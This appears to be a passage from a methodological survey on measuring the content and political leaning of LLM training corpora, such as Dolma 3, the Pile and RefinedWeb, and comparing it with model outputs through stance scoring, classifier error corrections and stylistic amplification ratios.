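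Very high counts are also worth checking, because the most repeated text on the web is rarely anyone's opinion. Elazar and colleagues found 1.8 million copies of a notice about registering to log in in the OSCAR corpus, and about 9 million runs of ten question marks in C4. If the newspaper prints the same appeal for donations under every article, a search for that appeal measures how many pages the newspaper has, not how many of them report on the dam.

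Counts from one corpus are a poor guide to counts from another. Across 747 sentences, Nik Khah found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the number of copies in OLMo 2's corpus and the number in the Pile. A correlation of 1 would mean that the sentences ranked in the same order in both, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo 2's corpus and ten times in the Pile.

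### Reworded and partly copied text

An editor who changes one word in a sentence hides it from an exact search. A common remedy is to cut the text into short overlapping sequences and calculate the fraction of them that occur in the corpus:

overlap = sequences found in the corpus / all sequences in the text

A passage of 30 words contains 21 ten-word sequences. If an editor replaces the fifteenth word, ten of those sequences change and 11 stay the same, an overlap of 52%. The same passage contains 26 five-word sequences, of which 21 stay the same, an overlap of 81%. With a cut-off of 80%, the passage therefore counts as copied when measured with five-word sequences but not with ten-word ones. Shorter sequences tolerate more editing but are also more likely to match by chance.

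Xu and colleagues used this method to check whether test questions for language models had leaked into web data. They cut each question or passage into sequences of 50 characters and called it clean if the overlap was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or more, and suspicious if it was in between. Up to 40% of the sampled passages from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty. Their formula counts a sequence as a match wherever it occurs, so the matches may come from different documents. This matters little for an unusual test question, but a news report full of stock phrases could score highly even if nobody had copied it. Requiring the matches to come from one document removes this problem.

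Overlap cannot detect synonyms. For that, researchers use word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it occurs. To compare two words, they calculate the cosine similarity of the lists a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their vector lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

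Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, combined word vectors with a suffix array, so that a search of 1.4 trillion tokens usually takes less than 0.3 seconds. The program compares two phrases word by word and combines the similarities c₁, c₂ and so on into one score:

score = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

The score for two phrases is close to the lowest of their word similarities, so several good matches cannot make up for one bad one. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, and the two phrases score 0.62. The program can also skip or insert words, with a penalty that is smaller for words such as "the".

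Yoneda and colleagues searched the educational subset of FineWeb for "olympics gold medalist" and listed similar phrases with their counts.

| Phrase | Score | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |

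Four of these phrases mean the same thing, and the exact search found only 0.7% of their combined occurrences. But no similarity cut-off separates them from the silver medallists. A cut-off of 85% misses 22,506 correct matches, and a cut-off of 82% includes 500 wrong ones. The problem could be worse for opinions, because "safe" and "unsafe" occur in similar contexts and so may have similar vectors.

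One way to choose a cut-off is to read a sample of matches at different scores and see where errors become too frequent. Yoneda and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.6 to search for leaked test questions. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the looser search flagged 36 more. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. Of those, 11 differed from the test question only in their numbers. That matters little in an arithmetic exercise, but the same kind of change would turn a report of 3 deaths into one of 300. Reading the matches also does not reveal the copies that the search missed. For instance, the program compares single words, so it does not recognise "U.S." and "United States" as equivalent.

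### Keyword lists

The simplest way to estimate how much of a corpus is about a subject is to count the pages that contain words from a list. This method can include irrelevant pages and miss relevant ones, and these errors can offset each other in the total. Suppose 200 pages in a corpus are about dam safety. A search for "dam" finds 150 pages, but only 90 are about dam safety, while the rest are about beavers or horse breeding, where a dam is a mother. The other 110 relevant pages use "reservoir", "embankment" or "spillway" instead. The total of 150 looks close to the true 200, but the search has a precision of 60% (the fraction of its matches that are relevant) and a recall of 45% (the fraction of relevant pages that it found).

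Counting listed words can flag harmless pages and make languages hard to compare. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues looked for harmful content using 17 terms for dangerous chemicals, including glycerine and nitric acid, which also appear on pages about soap and fertiliser. One of their lists of abusive words has 592 entries for English but only 21 for Italian, so fewer matches in Italian would not show that Italian pages are less abusive.

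Precision also varies between corpora. Elazar and colleagues used a fixed pattern to search for phone numbers and checked 100 random matches in each corpus by hand. In RedPajama, 94% of the matches were phone numbers, but in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, only 7% were. A list tested on one corpus therefore needs to be checked again on the next.

### Topic classifiers

A classifier uses the whole page, so it can recognise a page about dams even if the word "dam" never appears. For WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news article or personal blog. They had a large language model label 80,000 pages. They then trained a much smaller model, first on a million labels that took less compute to produce and then on the large model's labels. The small model labelled the whole sample of 200 billion tokens.

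Each page gets one topic and one format, so the definitions affect the counts. Financial crime goes under "Finance & Business", not "Crime & Law". Editorials count as "Nonfiction Writing", so counting only news articles leaves out some of the pages most likely to argue for a view. A page about an unsafe dam could plausibly go under engineering, utilities or politics, which belong to three different topics.

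The small classifier matched the large model's label on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format. In the worst category, agreement was 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. These figures are optimistic because they cover only pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, which excludes 14% of the topic labels and 21% of the format labels. They also measure agreement with another model, not with human readers.

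Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories, including level of education and depth of reasoning. For subjects it uses a scheme like a library's, which goes from science (5) to mathematics (51) to algebra (512). Essential AI compared its classifier's labels with those of two larger models, using a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

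A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On random pages, kappa was 0.88 for the broadest subjects, 0.81 for subjects as specific as mathematics and 0.63 for subjects as specific as algebra. The test was lenient because each model could give two labels and only one had to match. A researcher who needs labels for a subject as narrow as dam safety should expect more errors than the headline figures suggest.

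Essential AI also tested recall on pages from 42 websites that people had judged to be at least 90% mathematical. The large model that trained the classifier labelled 98.0% of these pages as mathematics, but only 0.5% of the whole sample. A simple word-based classifier had to accept 47.9% of the sample to find about as many. Pages from specialist websites are easy to identify, though, so recall may be lower for mathematics on a personal blog.

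Topic shares also depend on how the corpus was filtered. Wettig and colleagues compared their cleaned sample with what two quality filters would select from it. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours educational text, and the DCLM project's filter favours text resembling a reference set that consists mostly of chatbot conversations. The table shows percentages of the text.

| Category | Cleaned sample | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
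|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |

With the DCLM filter, comment sections go from slightly less text than news articles to more than three times as much.

Even a small error rate can swamp a rare topic. If p is the topic's true share of pages, r the classifier's recall and f the fraction of other pages that it wrongly includes, then:

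measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the topic makes up 1% of pages, and the classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly includes 2% of the rest. The measured share is 0.9% + 1.98%, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true figure. A researcher who knows r and f can reverse the calculation:

p = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

This gives 0.88/88, or 1%. To estimate r and f, someone has to read a random sample of pages the classifier accepted and another of pages it rejected. The rejected sample has to be large when the topic is rare, because it will contain few of the pages the classifier missed.

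## Measuring which viewpoints a corpus contains

A count of pages about a dam's safety does not show how many of them call the dam unsafe. To count opinions, a researcher has to separate a text's topic from its sentiment (how positive or negative its language is) and its stance (the side it takes on a particular question). The researcher also has to distinguish endorsing a view from reporting it, since a writer can report a view without sharing it. The four sentences below are all on the same topic.

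| Sentence | Sentiment | Stance on the dam | Does the writer endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council should be ashamed of ignoring those cracks. | Negative | Unsafe | Yes |
| Thankfully, the council has moved everyone out from below the cracked wall. | Positive | Unsafe | Yes |
| The rumour that the dam is unsafe has frightened families for nothing. | Negative | Safe | Yes |
| A retired engineer told the council that the dam is unsafe. | Neutral | Unsafe | No, only reports it |

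A search for "the dam is unsafe" finds the last two sentences, whose writers do not endorse that view, and misses the first two, whose writers do. Sentiment doesn't reliably identify a writer's view either, since the first and third sentences are both negative but take opposite sides. Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. In *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, Chatterjee and Bauer (2026) describe a tweet complaining that people fail to understand feminism even when someone explains it calmly. The tweet supports feminism, but a standard classifier labelled it as against.

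Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and a rebuttal has to mention the claim it rejects. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on false or hateful statements and on replies that rebutted them. GPT-4 labelled 10% of the rebuttals of misinformation as misinformation, and missed 8% of the real misinformation. An older fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the rebuttals. Newer models may do better, but even GPT-4's error rates matter when rebuttals are common. If 100 pages call a dam unsafe and 400 rebut them, a classifier with those rates would count about 132 pages as calling the dam unsafe, including about 40 of the rebuttals.

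### Labelling documents by outlet

The easiest way to label viewpoints is to give each document the political rating of the website it came from. Anyone can inspect and dispute the ratings, and no language model has to interpret the text. But the method works only for rated sites, and only if the corpus records each document's web address. The Pile and OLMo 3's post-training sets don't include this information.

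The result also depends on which outlets are on the list. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to the 2025 release of FineWeb and found that 24.8% of tokens, presumably counting only text from rated outlets, came from strongly partisan sources on the right and 22.4% from those on the left. Ceron and colleagues used a list of 94 large US news outlets and found that Dolma 3 contained more than five times as many documents from left-leaning outlets as from right-leaning ones (1.09% of documents against 0.20%).

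Much of the disagreement probably comes from the two studies' lists, although their corpora and units also differed. Of the 94 outlets, 74 counted as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning, so documents from left-leaning outlets would outnumber those from right-leaning outlets by 3.7 to 1 even if every outlet supplied the same number. An outlet counted as left-leaning if experts had rated more of its articles left than right, however many they had rated neutral.

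Outlet labels also give a political leaning to articles that have none. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, ran a classifier for political content on news articles from Common Crawl that had outlet-based labels. It classified only 33% of them as political. The researchers read examples from the rest and found that most were not about politics.

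Slant varies widely among an outlet's political articles. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, had two experts rate articles that about 100 US outlets published in 2019. They estimate that, after correcting for disagreement between the raters, 70% of the variation in slant is within outlets rather than between them. At both The New York Times and Fox News, at least half the articles were neutral or leaned away from the outlet's average.

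Earlier evidence supported outlet labels much more strongly. Volf and Simko cite a measurement by Baly and colleagues in which only 3.11% of individually labelled articles differed from their outlet's rating. Knowing the source can sway a rater, and the experts in the newer study could not see which outlet an article came from, which may explain part of the difference.

An outlet's average slant is still useful if the corpus contains a representative sample of its articles, but filtering can skew that sample. Braghieri and colleagues found strong slant in 43% of opinion articles but only 2% of other articles, so a filter that favours one kind changes the mix of views without changing the outlet labels.

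### Classifying each document

Classifying documents one by one avoids these problems and works on sites that nobody has rated, but it is slow. Ceron and colleagues needed about a day on one graphics processor to classify 100,000 documents. At that rate, classifying the 9.7 billion web documents in OLMo 3's pool would take more than 260 years, so researchers classify samples.

A classifier's average accuracy can also hide errors that distort a comparison between viewpoints. Labelling a left-leaning text as neutral removes one document from the left's total, but labelling it right-leaning also adds one to the right's. Chatterjee and Bauer trained small classifiers on tweets about some political issues and tested them on tweets about others. Their baseline model put about 61% of the partisan tweets on the opposite side, compared with 33% when the training and test sets covered the same issues.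 Larger models may be more accurate on unfamiliar issues, but researchers should check this for every issue they count.

Researchers can use each method to check the other. They can classify many articles from each rated outlet, average the results and compare the average with the outlet's rating. Braghieri and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on their experts' ratings, and found a correlation of 0.87 with an established measure of outlet slant. If an article's label conflicts with its outlet's rating, a researcher should read the article. It may be a guest column, or the classifier may have mistaken a quotation for the writer's opinion.

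A comparison of two methods is strongest when neither relies on the other. Ceron and colleagues restricted their outlet count to documents that their classifier had already labelled left or right, although they describe the count as classifier-free. The agreement between their two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

### The political content of six training sets

Ceron and colleagues made the broadest measurement so far of political leaning in open training data. They used reservoir sampling to draw documents from the final training mixtures. This method needs only one pass through a corpus and gives every document the same chance of selection. To draw N documents, the program keeps the first N it reads. After that, it accepts the i-th document with probability N/i, and each accepted document replaces a random one in the sample.

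The researchers drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other sets, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They then used two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to label each document left, neutral or right. If one model's label was neutral and the other's was left or right, they used the left or right label. If one was left and the other right, they used Gemma's.

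This rule finds more political documents than either model alone but also produces more false alarms. On a test set of news articles, it raised the fraction of left-leaning articles found from about 50% to 59%, and the fraction of neutral articles wrongly assigned a side from about 10% to 14%.

The team validated the classifier on two sets of documents. The news set has 2,923 articles with expert ratings from Braghieri and colleagues' project. For the web set, two annotators read 200 documents from Dolma and marked each one's stance on eight policy issues as supportive, opposed or neutral. The team then converted these stances into left or right labels.

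| Test set | True label | Documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Left | 1,148 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| News | Neutral | 1,148 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| News | Right | 627 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Web | Left | 81 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Web | Right | 64 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The annotators' agreement on the web set, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.66. It ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy (cutting budgets and debt). One annotator was an author of the study.

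Scores were better on the web set than on news, but the web task was easier. The team chose documents that resembled statements about policy. The test of political leaning included no neutral documents, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier gives a political label to a recipe or a product page.

The next table shows the classifier's results for all six training sets, as percentages of the sampled documents.

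| Training set | Stage | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

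Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, but both are rare. In the first four sets, an average of 5.4% of documents lean either way. Their share of the whole mixture is lower still, because the samples exclude code and mathematics. The left-to-right ratio of 1.77 in Dolma 3 therefore corresponds to a difference of only 1.67 percentage points between the two groups' shares of the sampled documents.

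The higher ratios in post-training come from even smaller shares. Some of the most common topics among these politically labelled documents have keywords such as "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respect". They look like conversations in which a chatbot declines or softens a request. Refusing to repeat a stereotype may or may not count as a left-leaning opinion, depending on the definition, and the choice of definition could change the ratio considerably.

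### What classifier error does to the ratio

Ceron and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 1.73 to 1.82 for Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not classifier error, which could be much larger. The table below recalculates the ratio under different assumptions about classifier error.

| Assumption | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are correct | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
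| Precision and recall are the same as on the news set | 5.40% | 2.31% | 2.33 |
| Each side wrongly includes 1% of neutral documents | 2.90% | 1.23% | 2.36 |
| The left wrongly includes 2% of neutral documents, the right none | 1.96% | 2.17% | 0.90 |

The second row multiplies each share by precision, to remove false matches, and divides by recall, to add the missed documents. For the left, the calculation is 3.84% × 0.83 / 0.59. The last two rows subtract only the false matches, assuming that 94% of the sample is neutral.

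The second and third rows have almost the same ratio, but one implies that 7.7% of documents lean left or right and the other only 4.1%. In the last row, a small error on one side reverses the result, but such a reversal seems unlikely because the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones in both tests. Ceron and colleagues also suggest that they may have underestimated the left's share. Dolma 3 probably contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

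The news-set correction in the second row is not reliable, because precision depends on how common each label is. If p is the true share of left-leaning documents, r the classifier's recall and f the fraction of other documents that it wrongly labels left, then:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

With a recall of r = 0.59 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.01, precision is 97% when left-leaning documents make up 39% of the total, as in the news set, but 71% when they make up 4%. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second corpus has many more other documents for each left-leaning one, so a larger share of the matches are false.

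The correction for rare topics works better, because it uses r and f instead of precision. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With three labels, errors can also move documents between left and right, so its single formula becomes a set of equations:

labelled left = a × L + b × R + c × N

labelled right = d × L + e × R + g × N

L + R + N = 1

L, R and N are the true shares of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents in the corpus. The classifier labels fractions a, b and c of these groups, respectively, as left, and fractions d, e and g as right. The share of all documents labelled left is therefore aL + bR + cN, and the share labelled right is dL + eR + gN. The true shares also sum to one, so L + R + N = 1. Once a researcher has estimated the six rates from hand-checked documents, these three equations determine the three true shares.

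Even these rates carry over only if the documents within each label are of the same kind, though the mix of labels may change. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) makes this assumption explicit. It doesn't hold here, because neutral news articles differ in kind from neutral web pages. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. At that rate, mistakes alone would produce political labels for about 13% of the documents in Dolma 3, but only 6% received one. The rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, though neither test set shows how much lower.

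Reusing error rates can also reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. One measure of a marker's quality, r − f, is 1 for perfect marking and 0 for guessing. The same marker scored 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, using one set of error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A researcher who compares the Pile with Dolma 3 using error rates from news articles takes a similar risk.

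As with rare topics, the remedy is to read random samples of the documents under each label, separately for each corpus. If 2% of Dolma 3's neutral-labelled documents actually leaned left, they would add 1.9 percentage points to the left's share, half as much again as the classifier found. Yet a random sample of 1,000 neutral-labelled documents would contain only about 20 of them.

### Limits of a left–right scale

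A single left-right scale groups unrelated opinions under one label. In Ceron and colleagues' analysis, the topics specific to right-leaning documents included Christianity, gun laws and net neutrality. A person can hold a right-leaning view on one of these topics and a left-leaning view on another, and a document can express both.

The team therefore also measured stances on eight policy issues, using GPT-5.4 mini as the classifier. For each issue, they calculated a stance score:

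stance score = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

A score of 1 means every document with a stance supports the policy, and −1 means every one opposes it. The table shows the scores calculated from their counts for RefinedWeb.

| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
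| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

All eight scores lean left, but by very different amounts. On migration, the documents are almost evenly divided, even though the overall ratio for RefinedWeb is 2.27. The migration score comes from only 514 of 194,335 documents. The formula excludes neutral documents, so a score doesn't measure how much a corpus discusses an issue. The classifier's precision varied by issue and was lowest for law and order, at 69%. The team later compared these scores with the models' answers.

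The labels also reflect American politics. The classifier's instructions define left and right by the positions of the Democratic and Republican parties. They give "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax" as left-leaning, and list support for social programmes as a left-leaning position. By that standard, a British page in favour of public healthcare could count as left-leaning, although the main British parties of both left and right support it. The news set contains only US articles from 2019. Both expert raters described themselves as weakly liberal. Braghieri and colleagues checked their model's ratings against those of Ad Fontes Media, which uses panels from across the political spectrum, and found a correlation of 0.83.

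The cutoff between neutral and partisan can determine which side appears larger in a corpus. Braghieri and colleagues' model rated about a million news articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). It gave 37% a score of zero, and 75% of the rest leaned left, so left-leaning articles outnumber right-leaning ones three to one if any slant counts. But if only scores of at least 2 in either direction count, the right is slightly ahead, with 6% of all articles to the left's 5%.

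Ceron and colleagues labelled text "neutral" if it was not about politics, discussed politics in a balanced way, or argued for a centrist position. They examined 30,000 neutral documents from the six training sets and found that most were not political, but 2.2% belonged to a cluster about government and elections. If the proportion is the same in Dolma 3, this cluster contains nearly as many of its documents as the whole right-leaning group. Of the documents that lean either way, 64% lean left. Adding the cluster to the total would reduce the left's share to about 48%, without changing the ratio of left to right.

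Ceron and colleagues say they want developers to document what their training data contains, so that others can examine how it relates to a model's behaviour. They do not treat the imbalance as something to correct. They argue that real neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion equal space could mean including defences of Nazism.

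## Measuring how often the model expresses the same thing

A corpus count can be compared with a model's behaviour only if both measure the same thing. If 60% of a corpus's pages about a particular dam call it unsafe, the matching figure for a model is the percentage of its answers about the dam that call it unsafe. The number of times the model writes "unsafe" per thousand words is not a substitute, because it can be high when few answers call the dam unsafe and low when most do.

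The unit of measurement matters because a longer text has more chances to contain any given feature. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) used conversations in which language models had replaced one of two human speakers, and measured how often each reply reused grammatical structures from the line before it. In all eight pairs of base model and assistant, the assistant reused more structures. But the assistants' replies also contained more structures. Among replies with equal numbers of structures, the assistants' odds of reusing a structure were about 40% lower.

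The questions should also be in the same language as the text counted in the corpus. Models imitate human style better in English than in Czech, according to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), so English results may not hold in other languages.

Results also depend on the kind of text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared the grammar of conversations, academic introductions, instructions, stories and news reports written by seven assistants with that of human texts of the same kind. The model closest to the human texts varied with the kind of text. Every model differed from the human texts by more than chance alone would produce, which the team measured by comparing random sets of 600 human texts with each other.

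### Choosing how to question the model

Testing a base model shows the effect of pretraining and midtraining, but claims about what users read require testing the assistant.

Forced choices such as "agree" or "disagree" are easy to score, but few users ask for them. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models' answers to a popular political questionnaire changed when they no longer had to choose an option, and changed again when they could respond at length. Free text also resembles the documents in a corpus more closely, but someone has to judge which view it expresses. Human judges are too slow for hundreds of thousands of answers, so *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) used an automatic stance classifier. Ideally, a researcher applies the same classifier to both the corpus and the answers, and has people check a sample from each.

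To estimate how often a model expresses a view, researchers need many random samples at a temperature of 1, because lower temperatures make rare choices rarer. If a model gives a semicolon a 1% chance and a full stop 99%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the semicolon's chance to 0.14%. For a claim about a particular product, though, researchers need to use the same settings its users get.

The way refusals are counted can change the result. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 30 times, disagrees 10 times and declines to answer 60 times. Leaving out the refusals gives a stance score of (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. Counting them as neutral gives 20/100, or 0.2. The first score describes the opinions the model expresses, and the second describes what a user can expect on average. Reporting the refusal rate alongside either score avoids confusion.

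### Asking about 239 statements

Ceron and colleagues designed their questions so that no single wording would decide the result. They used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week. Of these statements, 193 concern at least one of the eight policy issues the team also measured in the corpora. The table shows how the team varied each question.

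| What varies | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The original, three paraphrases, a negation, and a version with the opposite meaning but no "not" | 6 |
| Instruction | Six wordings, each with the answer options in both orders | 12 |
| Random sample | Repeated answers at a temperature of 1 | 30 |

This gives 6 × 12 = 72 versions of each statement and 72 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement, for a total of 516,240 answers per model. The team converted the answers into a score from −1 to 1 for each policy, leaving out statements that the model did not answer.

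The method comes from an earlier study, *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested six assistants on a set of statements, using six wordings of the instruction. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer with all six wordings for 82.8% of the statements, but the smallest Llama 2 model did so for only 35.9%. For the other 64%, two researchers testing that Llama 2 model with different wordings could have reported different answers.

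The models had more trouble with negation. When six students answered both a statement and its negation, Cohen's kappa between the two sets of answers was −0.69, where −1 would mean they always reversed their answer. The models scored between −0.10 and −0.36, so they often gave the same answer to both. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and larger ones were generally more consistent, so current assistants may do better.

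Negated statements help expose a model that agrees with everything, but they don't fully remove the resulting bias from its score. Such a model would be scored as supporting a policy in the four versions that keep the original meaning and opposing it in the two that reverse it. If all six versions count equally, its score for that statement is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, even though it has no preference. Averaging the four and the two separately, then taking the mean of those averages, would give zero.

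A model that agrees with everything can also appear to have a political leaning. In the 2024 study, left-wing and centrist parties tended to agree with the statements, so a simulated model that always agreed matched them more often than it matched right-wing parties. Ceron and colleagues therefore analysed the real models' agreements and disagreements separately, and found that the models were closest to left-wing parties in both.

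Base models, which often continue a prompt without following its instructions, produced weak signals even with 2,160 answers per statement. For example, they might follow "Do you agree or disagree?" with the next question in a survey. In the later study, Pythia's scores were statistically indistinguishable from zero on four of the eight issues, and those of Falcon and the OLMo 3 base model on two. Pythia also gave many invalid answers.

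A score near zero may mean that the model's answers don't depend on the statement, rather than that its views are balanced. If only 30% of the answers depend on the statement and the rest are random, a score that should be 0.6 falls to 0.18. One alternative is to give the base model the opening of a document, such as an article about the dam, and classify what it writes next.

### The amplification ratio

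For phrases and punctuation, a program can count the same feature in the corpus and in the model's outputs. Dividing one rate by the other gives the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = frequency in the outputs / frequency in the corpus

A ratio of 1, or 100%, means that the feature is equally common in the model's outputs and in the corpus. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, calculated ratios for 24 stylistic features in 13 models, using 1,000 outputs from each. The corpus rates came from 100,000 documents from Dolma for the OLMo models, and 100,000 from the Pile for all the others. The table gives some of the results.

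| Feature | Average ratio | Highest ratio for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 16,853% | 209,675% |
| "In conclusion" | 5,048% | 24,791% |
| "Delve into" | 3,660% | 17,759% |
| Bullet points | 3,063% | 13,855% |
| Em dashes | 18.4% | 129% |
| Semicolons | 3.2% | 11.5% |

On average, "delve into" appeared about 37 times as often in the models' writing as in the corpus documents, and semicolons appeared about a thirtieth as often. "Headers" are lines that begin with #, which marks a heading in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.

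Mahapatra proposes two causes. The first is that all 15 prompts ask for an explanation or analysis of subjects such as remote work, whereas the corpora also contain stories, conversations and much else. The outputs therefore reflect how often a feature occurs in explanatory writing, not how often it occurs overall. The second proposed cause is that some features, once used, become more likely to appear again. A header makes further headers more likely, but a semicolon has little effect on what follows.

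Self-perpetuation cannot produce a high ratio on its own. Headers also cluster in the training documents, and a model that had learned these patterns perfectly would reproduce both the clusters and the overall rate. Something else, such as the prompt, first has to make headers more likely than they are in the corpus. Mahapatra acknowledges that the study did not test either cause directly.

Mahapatra's temperature setting of 0.7 may also have contributed, because it makes rare punctuation rarer, as in the semicolon example above. However, Nieth and colleagues cite earlier research in which such settings had little systematic effect on broader measures of style.

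### How the baseline changes the ratio

The result for headings depends heavily on how developers extracted text from web pages. Pages mark headings with HTML code, which many extraction programs discard. For example, Common Crawl's ready-made text files contain no formatting for headings or bullet lists, according to *SWEb* (2024). In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) found Markdown headings in 3.97% of documents in the Pile, 0.98% in DCLM and 0.02% in Dolma's Common Crawl portion. If the baseline comes from the right corpus, a high ratio can show that models use more headings than their training text did. It does not show that they use more than human writers do, because people reading the original pages would have seen many more headings.

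Mahapatra's own baselines differ greatly between the two corpora. The table shows each feature as a percentage of tokens.

| Feature | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0.034% | 0.000042% |
| Bullet points | 0.112% | 0.0089% |
| Semicolons | 0.876% | 0.140% |
| "Delve into" | 0.00006% | 0.00042% |

Each sample contained roughly 30 million tokens, so the Dolma figure for headers represents only about 13 headers. The highest ratio in the study, 209,675% for an OLMo assistant, comes from dividing by that small number. Using the Pile as the baseline would reduce it to 259%. Without this model, the average ratio for headers falls from 16,853% to about 785%.

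Dolma may also be the wrong baseline for this assistant. The assistant belongs to the OLMo 2 family, whose training data includes web text from DCLM, as Ceron and colleagues note. Mahapatra cites the original Dolma corpus, but Freeburg's figures suggest that documents with headings are about 50 times as common in DCLM as in Dolma.

Mahapatra used the Pile as a substitute for the training data of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and the commercial models, which outsiders cannot examine. Mahapatra justifies this by arguing that the features have similar frequencies and rankings in the Pile and Dolma, but the table shows large differences for some of them. The ratio for semicolons is 3.2% against the Pile but would be 20% against Dolma. One likely reason is that the Pile contains program code, in which many lines end with semicolons. The ratio for "delve into" would fall from 3,660% to about 520%. The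 Pile can also make a ratio too low. According to Freeburg, Llama 3's developers removed Markdown symbols from their web text, so headers were probably rarer in Llama's training data than in the Pile.

Even the right corpus gives a misleading baseline if it mixes different kinds of text. Suppose 2% of a corpus consists of explanatory essays with 5 headers per 1,000 words, and the rest has 0.05. The overall rate is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.149. If a model asked for essays writes 6 headers per 1,000 words, its ratio is about 40 against the whole corpus but only 1.2 against the essays. The calculation splits into two parts:

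outputs / corpus = (outputs / essays) × (essays / corpus)

40 ≈ 1.2 × 34

The 34 comes from asking for essays, and only the 1.2 reflects a difference between the model and the essays it learned from.

Studies that compare models with people writing the same kind of text find large differences in some features, so the kind of text requested cannot explain them. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which models continued 500-word passages by human writers. Assistants used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the valley exposed", two to five times as often as people did. Two versions of GPT-4o used words such as "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

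### Whether post-training has an effect

Mahapatra also concludes that post-training does not cause the distinctive style of AI writing. That conclusion rests on four comparisons between a base model and an assistant, using the average ratio across the features.

| Model | Base | Assistant | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
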